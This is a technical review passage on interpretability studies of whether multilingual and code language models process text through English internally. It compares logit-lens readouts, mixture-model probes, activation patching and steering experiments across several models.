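Interventions provide some evidence that doesn't depend on the lens. In Llama-3.1-8B, *The Latin Substrate* identifies a few late attention heads that affect the choice of script. Replacing the outputs of five of them at every step changed romanized Hindi output to Devanagari on all 70 test prompts, while replacing those of five random heads never did. Setting the outputs of the ten strongest heads to zero switched 20% of the Devanagari responses to Latin letters, but switched no Latin responses to Devanagari.

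This fits their hypothesis that Latin script is the model's default, but the other 80% of responses stayed in Devanagari, so other parts of the model can also select the script. The steering results are more ambiguous because adding a vector moved the model out of Latin script more reliably than into it, and one might expect a default to be easier to reach.

### A pivot in programming languages

The same question applies to code models, because one model often writes a dozen programming languages. In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) had CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B translate code between seven languages, including Python, Java and C#. At each of the 32 layers, they compared the lens's top ten tokens with lists of English words and of keywords from 22 programming languages.

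English words and keywords had almost no probability until about layer 15. Their probability then rose above that of the correct next token before it fell below it again. English words had the most probability, followed by the combined keywords of all programming languages. Rust writes a range of numbers with two dots. For a loop translated into Rust, "until" and "through", which mean roughly the same as the dots, were among the readouts before them, much as "flower" appeared before "花".

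Kargaran and colleagues conclude that the model's concepts lie closer to English than to any programming language. The comparison is uneven, because an English dictionary contains far more words than a programming language has keywords. Programming languages also share keywords such as "if" and "return" with each other and with English. Many correct tokens are punctuation or variable names, which are on none of the word lists. Repeating the comparison with a French dictionary of the same size would test whether any long list of natural-language words scores well.

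#### The dispute over C# and Python

Kargaran and colleagues also compared the hidden states of code snippets, checking how often a snippet was more similar to its own translation than to any other snippet. C# aligned best with the other languages overall, and Python was among the worst.

Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, argue that two confounds make such comparisons unreliable. The first is that hidden states lie in a narrow cone. In CodeLlama, the average cosine similarity between random pairs was at least 0.74 at every layer. The second is code length, which varies from about 280 characters for an average Python solution to 1,700 for one in Rust. In Qwen2.5-Coder, the rank correlation between length and a language's apparent similarity to English reached 0.96 in absolute value.

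Diera and colleagues subtracted the average state and compared only solutions of 200 to 800 characters. With these controls, no programming language was at the center in all three models they tested. Ruby, Kotlin, Python and JavaScript were closest to English problem descriptions, while Java, C, C++ and Go were furthest.

They also tested each language as an intermediate by learning maps from other hidden states into that language's space, then trying to match solutions to the same problem. The most useful intermediate depended on what was being matched. PHP, C++ and JavaScript were nearly tied for matching code to code, while Ruby and Python were clearly best for matching English descriptions to code.

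The length criticism is serious for any claim about average similarity. The narrow cone does less damage to Kargaran and colleagues' measure, which depends only on whether the right pair is more similar than the wrong ones. If every cosine is too high by the same amount, the order doesn't change. Diera and colleagues used different code and a different measure, so their results weaken the case for C# as a center but don't directly refute the earlier figures. They didn't rerun the logit lens, so the English readouts remain unexplained. They also supplied the maps in their matching test themselves, so, as they acknowledge, the test can't show that a model itself goes through Ruby or Python.

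### Comparing the studies

"Switch" in the table means the approximate depth at which the target language or script takes over.

| Study | Model | Training mix | Seen in middle layers | Switch | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Llama-2 13B | 90% English | English | late layers | product over a word's tokens |
| same | Swallow 13B | Llama-2, then 90% Japanese | English and Japanese | after layer 25 of 40 | same |
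| same | LLM-jp 13B | half English, half Japanese | Japanese or English, by target | late layers | same |
| Nguyen and colleagues | OLMo 2 7B, two versions | English, then ten Asian languages | English | near layer 30 of 32 | probability of known answers |
| Trinley and colleagues | Aya-23-8B | described as balanced | English strongest, several others | after layer 27 of 32 | synonym sums above 0.1 |
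| same | Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B | Llama-2, then Chinese | Chinese | none clear | same |
| Tamo and colleagues | Qwen-3-32B | multilingual | English | after layer 55 of 64 | language identifier |
| same | BLOOM-7.1B | multilingual | mixed, little English | after layer 20 of 30 | same |
| *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* | CAT-Thinking 8B | Qwen-3, then Japanese | mostly Japanese, on inspection | none clear | top five tokens, English or not |
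| Qian and Scherrer | Gemma-3-4B | multilingual | English and Latin script | layer 24 of 34 | script and function-word masks |
| *The Latin Substrate* | Llama-3.1-8B | mostly English | romanized pieces | within the last ten layers | top token above 0.1 |
| Kargaran and colleagues | CodeLlama 7B | Llama-2, then mostly code | English and keywords | second half of 32 layers | word lists, top ten tokens |

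Differences between models within one study are the safest to interpret. Swallow, LLM-jp and Chinese-LLaMA all show more of the language that their developers added, which is good evidence for a link between training mix and pivot. But all three also have different vocabularies from Llama-2, so only the OLMo comparison isolates the effect of the training text. In that comparison, only the timing of the switch changed.

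Depths from different studies are much less comparable. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, Trinley and colleagues saw Chinese only in the final layers, while Qian and Scherrer put the choice of target language at layer 24 of 32. Trinley and colleagues' threshold of 0.1 delays a language's first appearance, and Qian and Scherrer's copying experiment detects when a state can influence the output, which may be several layers before the right word ranks first. Both differences would make the switch look later in Trinley and colleagues' results, even if nothing differed inside the model.

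The scoring rule can also change which language seems to dominate. English could lead in Qwen-3-32B under a language identifier, which counts every English word, but barely appear under a score based on known answers. Synonym sets may partly explain why several languages appear in Aya's middle layers. They can't explain why Aya differs from Llama 3.1, since both models were scored with the same sets, but they make Aya hard to compare with LLM-jp.

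Subject matter seems to make little difference. With the model and scoring method fixed, Bayazit and colleagues found similar curves for questions from the humanities, social sciences and technical fields. The curves could differ substantially between models.

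## Whether the English signal comes from the model or from the lens

Nearly every English readout in the last two sections came from multiplying a hidden state by the unembedding matrix. This always produces a ranking of vocabulary tokens, even if the hidden state represents a concept in no particular language. Most vocabularies also have more whole-word tokens for English than for other languages, as the Llama-2 word lists showed. Some of the English in these readouts could therefore come from the vocabulary and the matrix, regardless of what the model computed in its middle layers.

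### How the output matrix can favor English

A token's logit depends on the length of its vector as well as on the angle between the vector and the state. In the largest Llama-2 model, Wendler and colleagues found an average length of 1.52 and a standard deviation of 0.23. Suppose the vectors for "flower" and "花" are at the same angle to a middle-layer state, with a cosine of 0.08, but their lengths are 1.75 and 1.29, one standard deviation above and below the average. A normalized state has a length of about 90.5, so the logits are 12.7 and 9.3, and the lens makes "flower" about 28 times as probable as "花". Anyone with the weights can check whether English tokens have longer vectors.

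*A Universal Vibe?* (2026) looked for features of informal language in English, Hebrew and Russian in Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google chat model. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits hidden states into many separate features. Each feature has a vector in the same space as the hidden states, and the study multiplied these vectors by the unembedding matrix. Some features distinguished informal text only in Hebrew or Russian, but their highest-scoring tokens were still often English. The study attributes this to a systematic English bias in the matrix.

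But the model uses the same matrix to produce its real output. When the study steered Gemma with these features, about 10% of the completions switched toward English. The tilt toward English is thus a property of the model, and the logit lens is artificial only in applying the matrix at a layer where the model doesn't.

Shani and Basirat (2025), in *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models*, argue that token probabilities oversimplify processing spread across many directions. Their alternative method identifies the language of a hidden state without using the vocabulary.

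### A mixture model of each language's states

The method describes where each language's hidden states usually lie. For a single layer, it has four steps:

1. Run the model on sentences in every language and store the hidden states.
2. Reduce the states to their principal components, keeping enough of them to account for 98% of the variance.
3. Compute the mean and spread of each language's states. These define a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud that is densest at its center.
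4. For a new state, compare the densities of all the clouds at that point.

Together, the clouds form a Gaussian mixture model. If every language has equal weight, the probability that a reduced state $x$ belongs to language $\ell$ is

$$q(\ell) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_\ell, \Sigma_\ell)}{\sum_k \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)}$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the density of a cloud with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Suppose only one component remains, with French centered at 2, English at −2 and a variance of 1 for both. A state at 0.5 is closer to the French center. The French cloud is about 7.4 times as dense there, so French gets a probability of 0.88 and English 0.12.

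Shani and Basirat applied this to mGPT and BLOOM, two multilingual models with 1.3 and 1.7 billion parameters, using 100 parallel sentences in each of nine languages. They scored each language by the average probability it received on text in the other eight. In the middle layers, most languages, including English, scored about 0.1. English should have scored higher than the others there if the models translated everything into English internally. Shani and Basirat conclude that the middle layers form a shared space that no single language dominates.

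With nine languages, though, a mixture model that couldn't tell them apart would give each one a probability of 1/9, or about 0.11. A score of 0.1 could therefore mean either that the languages share a space or that the method has lost the information needed to separate them.

Hindi scored highest in the middle layers of both models. In mGPT, the mixture model assigned 15% to 35% of the words in each of the other languages to Hindi and less than 5% to English, even though English and Russian are especially prominent in mGPT's training text. Shani and Basirat suggest that Hindi's script, punctuation or tokenization may be responsible. Hidden-state geometry evidently has its own biases, which can favor a language nobody has proposed as a pivot.

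### Three probes on the same hidden states

Bayazit and colleagues compared the mixture model with the plain and tuned lenses by applying all three to the same hidden states. They used up to 12 language models, most with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and up to 27 languages. One test set was 882 exam questions from the INCLUDE benchmark, in ten languages other than English. For each question, they took the hidden states at five positions starting from the middle of the prompt. They fitted the mixture models on up to 100 sentences per language. For the lenses, they decoded short continuations and used GlotLID to identify the language of each one.

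Each probe gives a probability for every candidate language, which they summarized with four measures:

- Entropy is high when the probe spreads its probability evenly across languages. It is the same formula as before, applied to languages instead of tokens.
- Dominance is the highest probability that any language receives.
- Pivot rate is the share of prompts for which the top language differs from the language of the prompt.
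- Agreement is the share of prompts for which two probes have the same top language.

Suppose the mixture model gives French 0.88 and English 0.12 for a French question, while the plain lens gives English 0.7 and French 0.3. Dominance is 0.88 under the mixture model and 0.7 under the lens. The question counts as a pivot only under the lens.

A high pivot rate means little when entropy is also high. A probe that picked one of eleven languages at random would show a pivot on 91% of prompts. In their analysis of training, Bayazit and colleagues therefore counted a pivot only if the top language had a probability of at least 0.6.

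#### More English through the plain lens

On the exam questions, the plain lens gave English more probability than the mixture model did, especially between 50% and 75% of the way through the layers. The difference was clearest in models with moderate multilingual ability. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the plain lens still gave English a large share at that depth, while the mixture model already favored the language of the question.

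The mixture model also showed languages mixing earlier. In Llama-2 and Aya-23, its dominance fell sharply near the first layers and recovered in the middle and later ones, whereas the lens results mostly changed much later. But the mixture model did register some pivots to English, as a comparison of three models shows:

| | Llama-2-7B | Aya-23-8B | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on INCLUDE | 27.7% | 40.1% | 53.1% |
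| English under the plain lens, in translation | often high | weaker | weakest |
| Mixture-model dominance | early drop, then recovery | early drop, then recovery | low until a late rise |
| Mixture-model pivots | to English and other languages | temporary rise toward English | almost all to languages other than English |

In the translation task, correct answers in the target language became probable earlier in Apertus, an open model with broad language coverage, than in the other two models.

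Bayazit and colleagues rank the models' multilingual ability by their accuracy on INCLUDE, which also depends on general knowledge. Llama-2 scored barely higher than GPT-2, which got 26.2%. The paper also reports how many bits each model needs to predict a sentence, averaged over 21 languages. Llama-2 did slightly better than Aya-23 on this measure (170.0 bits against 172.0), and Apertus did far better than both (138.3). Apertus was also far ahead on INCLUDE, so the contrast between Apertus and Llama-2 is more reliable than the order of all three.

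The translation scores may also exaggerate English for some target languages. Wendler and colleagues removed words that start with the same token as their English translation, but Bayazit and colleagues kept them. "Photo" could therefore count toward English when the model was about to write the French "photographier". This problem should largely not affect Arabic and Chinese targets.

The weaker English signal in Apertus doesn't show whether the English in Llama-2 comes from the lens or the model. Training on many languages affects both the unembedding matrix and the middle layers, so less English would be expected in either case.

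#### Changes during training

Bayazit and colleagues compared ten published versions each of OLMo 2 and Apertus, saved at points in training from about 210 billion to 4 trillion tokens. In OLMo 2, which is trained mainly on English, mixture-model dominance was high from the first version onward, so the languages occupied separate regions early. The lens's dominance took the first 20% to 30% of training to settle. Confident pivots then slowly became more common with the lens but remained rare with the mixture model.

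The results from both probes changed sharply in Apertus between 20% and 40% of the way through training, and dominance in the late layers then reached about 0.9. Two methods with different assumptions are unlikely to shift together by accident, so this was probably a real change in the model. Even so, the two probes seldom gave the same top language at any stage, in either model. Instruction tuning had much less effect than pretraining and didn't consistently increase the share of English.

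### When the mixture model discards the language

The second step of the mixture model keeps the directions with the most variance, but these may carry no information about language. Holmström and colleagues tested 21 models from five families, including the BLOOM model that Shani and Basirat had used, and found this problem in several of them. In Qwen3, SmolLM3 and every BLOOM model except the smallest, two dimensions accounted for 98% of the variance at the layer where the mixture model reported the most mixing.

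They then trained classifiers to identify which of ten languages a sentence was in. At the layers with strong mixing, a classifier given only the retained dimensions did no better than chance, while one given only the discarded dimensions was right 96% to 99% of the time. The mixture model had discarded the part of the state that distinguished the languages.

Outlier dimensions would be enough to cause this. If two of a state's 4,096 coordinates have standard deviations 320 times as large as those of the rest, those two account for 98% of the variance.

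The method can also miss real sharing between languages. Holmström and colleagues found that XGLM, a multilingual model, spreads its variance over thousands of dimensions. The mixture model showed almost no overlap between XGLM's languages, just as it did for OPT, which was trained mostly on English. But after fine-tuning on English tasks, XGLM averaged 0.55 on the same tasks in other languages, compared with 0.41 for OPT.

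None of the models in Bayazit and colleagues' comparison were among these 21, so it is unknown how many dimensions their mixture models kept or what those dimensions contained. The early mixing in Llama-2 and Aya-23 looks like what a mixture model would produce if it had lost information about the language. The weaker English between 50% and 75% of the layers is harder to explain this way, because such a mixture model would give every candidate language about the same probability, and theirs favored the language of the question. Training Holmström and colleagues' two classifiers on the same states would show which results to trust.

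### How a pivot could look like mixing

Even with all the dimensions included, a mixture model could miss an English pivot because it is refitted at every layer. In the one-component example, French states center on 2 and English states on −2. Suppose that by layer 20 the language model has converted all French states into English ones, so that they also center on −2. The French cloud is refitted to these states, so it moves to −2 too. The two clouds then coincide, and every state gets 0.5 for each language. The mixture model thus shows a complete conversion into English as an even mix of the two languages.

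Real French states probably also record that the text is French, since the model has to continue in French. Suppose a second component stores this record, with a value of 3 for French and −3 for English. The mixture model would then identify the state as French almost with certainty, even if the rest of the state favored English words. The lens could still decode "flower" from the same state, and both probes would be working correctly, because the mixture model measures how closely a state resembles those that French text usually produces, while the lens measures which token the state favors.

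Bayazit and colleagues conclude that the probes reveal different aspects of multilingual processing, and say they can't determine which probe is closest to the truth because nobody can observe a latent language directly. That seems right in general, but for the narrower question of whether French states become more like English ones, the mixture model's weak English signal is poor evidence against a pivot.

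The tuned lens doesn't settle the question either. On the exam questions, it moved probability away from English and toward the language of the question. It may have corrected a bias in the plain lens, or it may have erased a real detour, a risk that led Wendler and colleagues to avoid it. The shift also depends on the lens's training text, which Bayazit and colleagues balanced across 27 languages, so English made up only about 4%. Training a lens to match a model's output on such text does little to make it favor English. Fitting a second tuned lens on mostly English text would show how much of the shift comes from the balanced text.

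### English as the model's default

A state could also decode as English because the model defaults to English when nothing selects another language. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found support for this in GPT-2 and LLaMA models. Transcoders approximate a model's feed-forward blocks with features that are easier to interpret. For each language, the study found a small group of features that were active on 50% to 100% of its tokens. Interventions confirmed that clusters of language features in the late layers controlled the output language. The dominant languages had fewer of the very frequent features than the others, so the study suggests that English is a default output language.

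On this account, a middle-layer state for "fleur" would decode as "flower" because the late layers have not yet added the features for Chinese. The English signal would come from the model, but the model would not have translated the word into English.

Interventions also suggest that the model defaults to English. When Qian and Scherrer copied hidden states between prompts in Gemma, a state from an unrelated sentence switched the output to English about as well as one from the matching sentence. Schut and colleagues found that steering vectors computed from English text worked better than those computed in the language of the prompt and answer. Neither result depends on decoding a middle layer, so a misleading readout can't explain them. But the changed states still pass through the unembedding matrix at the end, so a bias toward English in that matrix could contribute to both results.

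### Conclusions from an English readout alone

A bias toward English can explain why a decoded word is English, but not why it is the correct word. If "flower" rises on the "fleur" prompt but a control word such as "bread" does not, the state must contain information about the concept. A middle-layer readout is therefore better evidence of which concept a state represents than of which language the model is using.

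A reader may conclude from such a readout that the concept is decodable at that layer and that the output step would favor its English name there. Concluding that the model translates into English also requires evidence that later layers use the English representation. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* similarly describes its lens results as suggestive rather than causal, and *The Latin Substrate* treats lens results as a sign of what can be decoded.

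Two calculations can show how much of the English comes from the unembedding matrix. The first is to scale all token vectors to the same length and decode again. If "花" then becomes more probable than "flower" in the middle layers, the English word's lead came from vector length. The second is to decode random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the layer's real states, then add up the probabilities by language. If English receives 60% from random vectors and 62% from real ones, we can learn almost nothing about the prompt from the overall share of English.

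## Testing a pivot claim by changing the hidden state

Even if a middle layer decodes to "flower", the later layers might produce "花" without using anything English in that layer's hidden state. To test this, researchers modify the hidden state during a run and see how the output changes. The two main methods are activation patching and steering.

### Activation patching step by step

A patching experiment takes two prompts with different answers. The donor prompt supplies a hidden state, and the receiving prompt gets it. In the first experiment by Dumas and colleagues, the donor prompt calls for the Italian translation of the German word for "book" ("libro"). The receiving prompt calls for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon" ("柠檬"). The procedure has five steps:

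1. Run the donor prompt and store the hidden state at its last position after layer $l$.
2. Run the receiving prompt up to layer $l$ and overwrite the state at its last position with the stored one.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual.
4. Record the probabilities of four answers: "lemon" in Chinese, "lemon" in Italian, "book" in Chinese and "book" in Italian.
5. Repeat for every layer and for many pairs of prompts.

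In symbols, step 2 is

$$h^{(l)}_{\text{receiving}} \leftarrow h^{(l)}_{\text{donor}}$$

The four answers combine two concepts with two languages, so the output shows which part of the donor's state took effect. Patches at either end of the network are uninformative. Before the first layer, the patch changes nothing, because both prompts end in a quotation mark and so have identical embeddings at the last position. After the last layer, the donor's state can only produce the donor's answer. When the answer changes at a layer in between, the information has reached the last position by that layer, although the model may have computed it elsewhere and moved it there through attention.

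### Steering step by step

Steering keeps the original state and adds a vector $v$, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$:

$$h^{(l)} \leftarrow h^{(l)} + \alpha v$$

The added vector is usually the difference between two hidden states, such as those for "love" and "hate". *Activation Addition* computes it from a single pair of prompts, with no labelled data or training. In one example, a model continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but wrote a declaration of love after the vector was added.

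The analyst has to choose the layer and positions at which to add the steering vector, and how strong to make it. A weak vector does nothing, and a very strong one turns the text into nonsense, so the analyst also needs to measure fluency.

### Controls for both methods

Suppose a hidden state copied from a prompt with an English answer makes the model answer a Chinese prompt in English. The state may have supplied a particular English word or only a general signal to write English. It may also have disrupted the run so badly that the model fell back on its most common language.

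Donors from other sentences can separate the first two explanations. If a state from an unrelated sentence works equally well, the content of the sentence played no part. A random vector of the same length tests for disruption. An average of many states can also serve as a donor, but averaging cancels their differences and shortens the vector, so the analyst should scale it back to a typical length.

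To test a pivot claim, an analyst also needs to compare English with another language. On the "fleur" prompt, the analyst could remove the direction for "flower" at a middle layer and add the direction for "bread". If the later layers depend on the English word, the output should change from "花" to "面包", the Chinese word for bread. But if the same swap with the German words "Blume" and "Brot" works just as well, the later layers respond to the concept, and English has no special role.

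A failed patch is harder to interpret than a successful one, because a patch changes one position at one layer, and later layers can still read the original information from other positions.

### Changing the language without the concept

Dumas and colleagues ran their experiment on Llama-2-7B with 200 pairs of prompts. The output changed twice as they moved the patch deeper:

| Layer of the patch | Most probable answer | Concept from | Language from |
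|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "柠檬" (lemon in Chinese) | receiving prompt | receiving prompt |
| 12–16 | "limone" (lemon in Italian) | receiving prompt | donor |
| 17–31 | "libro" (book in Italian) | donor | donor |

From layer 12, the state at the last position determines the output language. It doesn't yet contain the concept, so later attention heads fetch "lemon" from the receiving prompt, and the model writes it in Italian. From about layer 16, the model outputs the donor's concept instead.

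The English phase that Wendler and colleagues found in the same model family begins around the middle of the network, at about the depth where the concept appears in the hidden state. By then, the state has already encoded the output language for several layers, so the model doesn't select an English word before determining which language to answer in. It could still use an English form of the concept on the way to the answer, but the patch doesn't test that.

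A follow-up by Dumas and colleagues explains why the early layers show neither language. They took donor states from prompts in the same format but with random words and languages, so that no sensible answer existed. Inserting these states at layers 0 to 11 did not make the correct answer less likely, so the last position held nothing specific to the translation at those layers. When the donor prompt contained only a label and a quotation mark, the correct answer became less likely from layer 4 onward. They suggest that the state at these layers mainly marks where the answer should go.

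The "limone" stage was weaker in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5-7B, where the output language and the concept seem to reach the last position closer together.

### Averaging a concept over languages

These results fit two accounts. The model may represent a concept separately from its language, or it may keep a French "lemon" and a German "lemon" and have a way to translate each into Chinese. Dumas and colleagues tested this by averaging states from several languages. If each state is the sum of a concept part $z_C$ and a language part $z_{\ell}$, the average over $k$ languages is

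$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\big) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

If the model represents a concept partly in a form shared across languages, averaging hidden states from several languages preserves the concept and blends the language-specific parts. If there is no shared part, the average should be a mixture that no translation mechanism can use.

The researchers replaced the hidden state at the last token of the word to be translated, at one layer and all later ones. Otherwise, the prompt's last position could have read the original word at a deeper layer. With a single donor, the model translated the donor's concept into Chinese whenever the patch began at or before layer 15. When they averaged the states of donors whose words were in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, the probability of the correct Chinese word went up.

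Averaging across languages might help just by removing noise, so the researchers also averaged over five German–Italian prompts that contained the same word but different examples. This didn't improve the results. They suggest that the model maps a given word to its concept better in some languages than in others, so averaging across languages acts as a kind of majority vote.

Because one of the five donor words was in Chinese, like the answer, part of the improvement could come from a donor that already contained the correct word. Another experiment is less open to this objection. Dumas and colleagues patched averaged states into prompts that call for a definition, and for one set of French definitions they used donors in Korean, Japanese, Estonian and Finnish. The resulting definitions were about as similar to dictionary definitions as those from ordinary prompting, or more similar.

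The averaging test is good evidence that languages share a representation of simple concepts, but that representation could be close to English. If the model converted German, Dutch and Russian words into one English-like vector, their average would be that vector, and it would translate equally well. The test is therefore stronger evidence against a separate concept for each language than for the language-neutral concept space that Wendler and colleagues propose. It also covers only common words for things that are easy to picture. Dumas and colleagues mention "Waldeinsamkeit", a German word for the feeling of being alone in the woods, as an example of a concept that may behave differently.

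### Nouns in English, articles in French

Schut and colleagues studied longer text and reached a different conclusion. They argue that models choose the important words in a space centered on English. Part of their evidence comes from readouts taken as Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat gliding over the water of a lake. In these readouts, the nouns "eau", "lac" and "soleil" (water, lake and sun) appeared first in English, but "du" and "le" did not.

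For Mandarin text, the readouts contained the English equivalent of 71% of the generated words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B. Multilingual training may reduce this routing through English. Smaller models may also rely on it more, but size is a doubtful explanation because Aya has half as many parameters as Llama and showed less English.

### Steering with English and with the text's own language

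Schut and colleagues also support their case with a steering experiment. They chose 72 words and collected ten sentences and ten open-ended prompts for each in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. GPT-4o wrote the material, and native speakers corrected it. For "bus", one prompt was "She took a", which could also continue with "walk".

Schut and colleagues made a topic vector for each word by comparing hidden states from that word's sentences with those from contrasting sentences. They used a second vector to encourage the intended output language. They counted steering as successful if the output contained the target word and didn't collapse into repetition. English topic vectors generally worked best, even when the prompt and the output were both in another language. They argue that if the concept space were universal, vectors from any language should work equally well.

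That argument assumes the vectors are equally good. A model trained mostly on English may extract a clearer "bus" vector from English sentences. Dumas and colleagues make the same point in their majority-vote explanation, in which languages differ in how reliably the model finds the concept. Tokenization also favors English. In Llama-3.1-70B, the English words averaged 1.39 tokens, compared with 1.80 for Mandarin and more than 2 for the other three languages. In Mixtral, the averages were 1.31 for English and 3.52 for Mandarin.

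Combining the two methods could resolve this question. An analyst could average the Dutch, French and German vectors for "bus" and test the average on Mandarin prompts. If it worked as well as the English vector, noise would explain the English advantage. If the English vector still worked better, that would support Schut and colleagues.

The results of their other intervention experiment are compatible with a shared space. They asked a question about a capital city in two languages and blended the hidden states. The answers stayed roughly as accurate as in the two original languages, but the output language changed with the blend and tended toward English.

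Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, found a smaller difference between languages. They steered the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text in Llama-2 and Llama-3 with a vector for the difference between "good" and "bad", using the words either in English or in the language of the text. For 1,000 text openings per language, they added the vector at layer 17 with a strength of 5. They included an instruction about the language of the text because the models tended to revert to English.

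Steering with English words worked about as well overall as steering with native ones, and sometimes better. When Llama-2 continued Spanish text, English words lowered the average sentiment score from 0.144 to 0.097, while Spanish words barely changed it, to 0.143. In one Chinese comparison, Chinese words raised the average perplexity of Llama-2's output from 15 to 546, while with English words it was 14. The scores varied widely between random seeds, so a few bad runs probably account for most of that increase. Fluency therefore needs to be measured separately, and one pair of words per language is too few to rank the languages.

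### English words that change sums, code, images and sounds

Wu and colleagues propose that models place inputs with similar meanings near one another in a shared space, whatever the language or medium, and that English tokens help to interpret this space. They tested this proposal by using English words to change how models process other kinds of data.

In arithmetic, they steered Llama-2 and Llama-3 toward writing a number that was one too small. For "4=1+3", they added a difference between hidden states for the number words at the plus sign, so that the model would write 2 instead of 3. They counted a success only if the model then completed the equation as "4=1+2+1". At the best steering strengths, this happened in more than 90% of 846 sums. However, the final "+1" may not be much evidence about the steering, because once the model has written "4=1+2", it could complete the sum from that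 text alone, without any trace of the added vector.

The other tests used token vectors from the output matrix:

- **Code.** The Python function `range` accepts an end value alone or a start and an end. Adding the vector for "start" minus the vector for "end" made Llama-2 write the longer form in up to 67% of 159 calls that had used the shorter one.
- **Images.** Chameleon, a model that processes images and text, saw pictures with two colors. Wu and colleagues replaced the states for one colored area with the vector for a third color minus the vector for the original. At the best layers, the model named the new color and the untouched one in more than 80% of 48 cases.
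- **Sounds.** SALMONN, an audio model, heard an animal and had to say whether it was a mammal. Adding the name of a different animal moved the answer in the expected direction.

The second color in the image test is a useful control because a vector that only made the model more likely to say "blue", for example, could have affected the answer for both areas. The sound test goes further because the answer is "yes" or "no", so the model has to use the added animal's name and not just repeat it.

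These experiments show that later layers can use English directions when researchers insert them. To show that the models normally depend on such directions, researchers would have to remove them and find that performance drops. Wu and colleagues also didn't try words from another language in their tests on sums, code, images or sounds. If French animal names changed SALMONN's answers just as much, the results would support a common space but not a special role for English.

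### Four donors for each layer

Qian and Scherrer used the most thorough set of controls of these studies. They looked for sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another. A sentence might come out well from Hindi into English, for example, and badly from Kashmiri into Chinese. They copied the state at the last position of the successful prompt into the unsuccessful one, one layer at a time, and compared four donors:

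| Donor | How they made it | Contains the tested sentence? |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | state from the same sentence in the successful direction | yes |
| Shuffled | state from another sentence in the successful direction | no |
| Mean | average of all successful states, scaled to a typical length | hardly |
| Mean difference | average successful state minus average unsuccessful one, added as a steering vector | hardly |

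Their main model was Gemma-3-4B. For six pairs of translation directions, the successful prompt called for English and the unsuccessful one for another language. They scored the output against the English translation with chrF++, which measures overlap in characters and words. The figures are gains over the unpatched output, averaged over 980 sentences:

| Layer | Matched | Shuffled | Mean | Mean difference |
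|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| 16 | 28.5 | 28.5 | 31.8 | 29.4 |

All four donors switched the output to English at the same depth. The switch therefore didn't depend on the sentence, and a single added direction was enough to produce it.

The matched donor began to do better one layer later. At layer 17, its gain was 36.1, against 31.8 for the shuffled donor. To separate content from language, Qian and Scherrer tested seven pairs in which both prompts had the same output language. At layer 17, the matched donor improved the score by 1.79 points, while the shuffled donor, which came from the wrong sentence, lowered it by 2.35. This is the expected result if the state now carried content.

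They found the same depth with multiple-choice reading questions that Gemma answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. With the matched donor, accuracy rose from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17. With the shuffled and mean donors, it leveled off at about 0.26 and 0.24, close to chance for four options. The state may have transferred only the letter of the right option, which is the same in every language, so this test is weaker evidence about meaning than the translations are.

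Donors that called for a language other than English or another well-represented one in Latin script took effect much less often, and mostly at layers 22 to 24. They switched the output from Khmer to Chinese in 44% of cases, far more often than from Nynorsk to Swedish. The design may have made switches between closely related languages less likely, because Qian and Scherrer patched the state only while the model was choosing its first token. A Swedish sentence and its Nynorsk translation can easily begin with the same token, and the label for Nynorsk was still in the prompt when the model generated the rest.

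#### Replications and the search for an English feature

The order was the same in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen, all four donors again switched the output together. In Llama, the output changed more gradually, over layers 10 to 13, and the matched donor already had a small advantage of 0.74 points at layer 13. On the reading questions, matched donors reached 0.99 in Qwen and 0.98 in Llama by the last layer, while shuffled donors stayed near 0.25.

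Qian and Scherrer also looked for the English signal among the features of a sparse autoencoder. In Gemma, the 50 most relevant features accounted for 80% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful states at layer 13, but only 48% at layer 15 and 54% at layer 16, where the switch takes place. Adding and removing hand-checked language features left the share of English output at 0–5%, while inserting the full donor states raised it to 76–97%. An analyst who relied on such features alone would have missed the signal.

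### How much of the lens's English a default could explain

Qian and Scherrer interpret the early signal as an English default, which later layers override when the prompt requires another language. Such a default could make the lens show "flower" even if the model hasn't translated anything into English.

A toy model with three coordinates shows how. The first coordinate stands for language (positive for English, negative for Chinese), the second for the concept of a flower and the third for bread. The token vectors are (2, 2, 0) for "flower", (2, 0, 2) for "bread", (−2, 2, 0) for "花" and (−2, 0, 2) for "面包". Leaving out normalization gives these readouts:

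| State | "flower" | "bread" | "花" | "面包" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English signal only (1, 0, 0) | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Concept only (0, 1, 0) | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| Both (1, 1, 0) | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Concept with Chinese signal (−1, 1, 0) | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.12 |

The concept alone leaves the two words for flower tied, and the English signal puts the English one ahead. It also puts "bread" ahead of "面包", though both are unrelated to the prompt. In the concept-space account, unrelated English words should gain nothing, so scoring them would help separate the two explanations. The cluster of English words on the map of Llama-2's hidden states suggests that a general preference for English is at least part of the explanation in that model.

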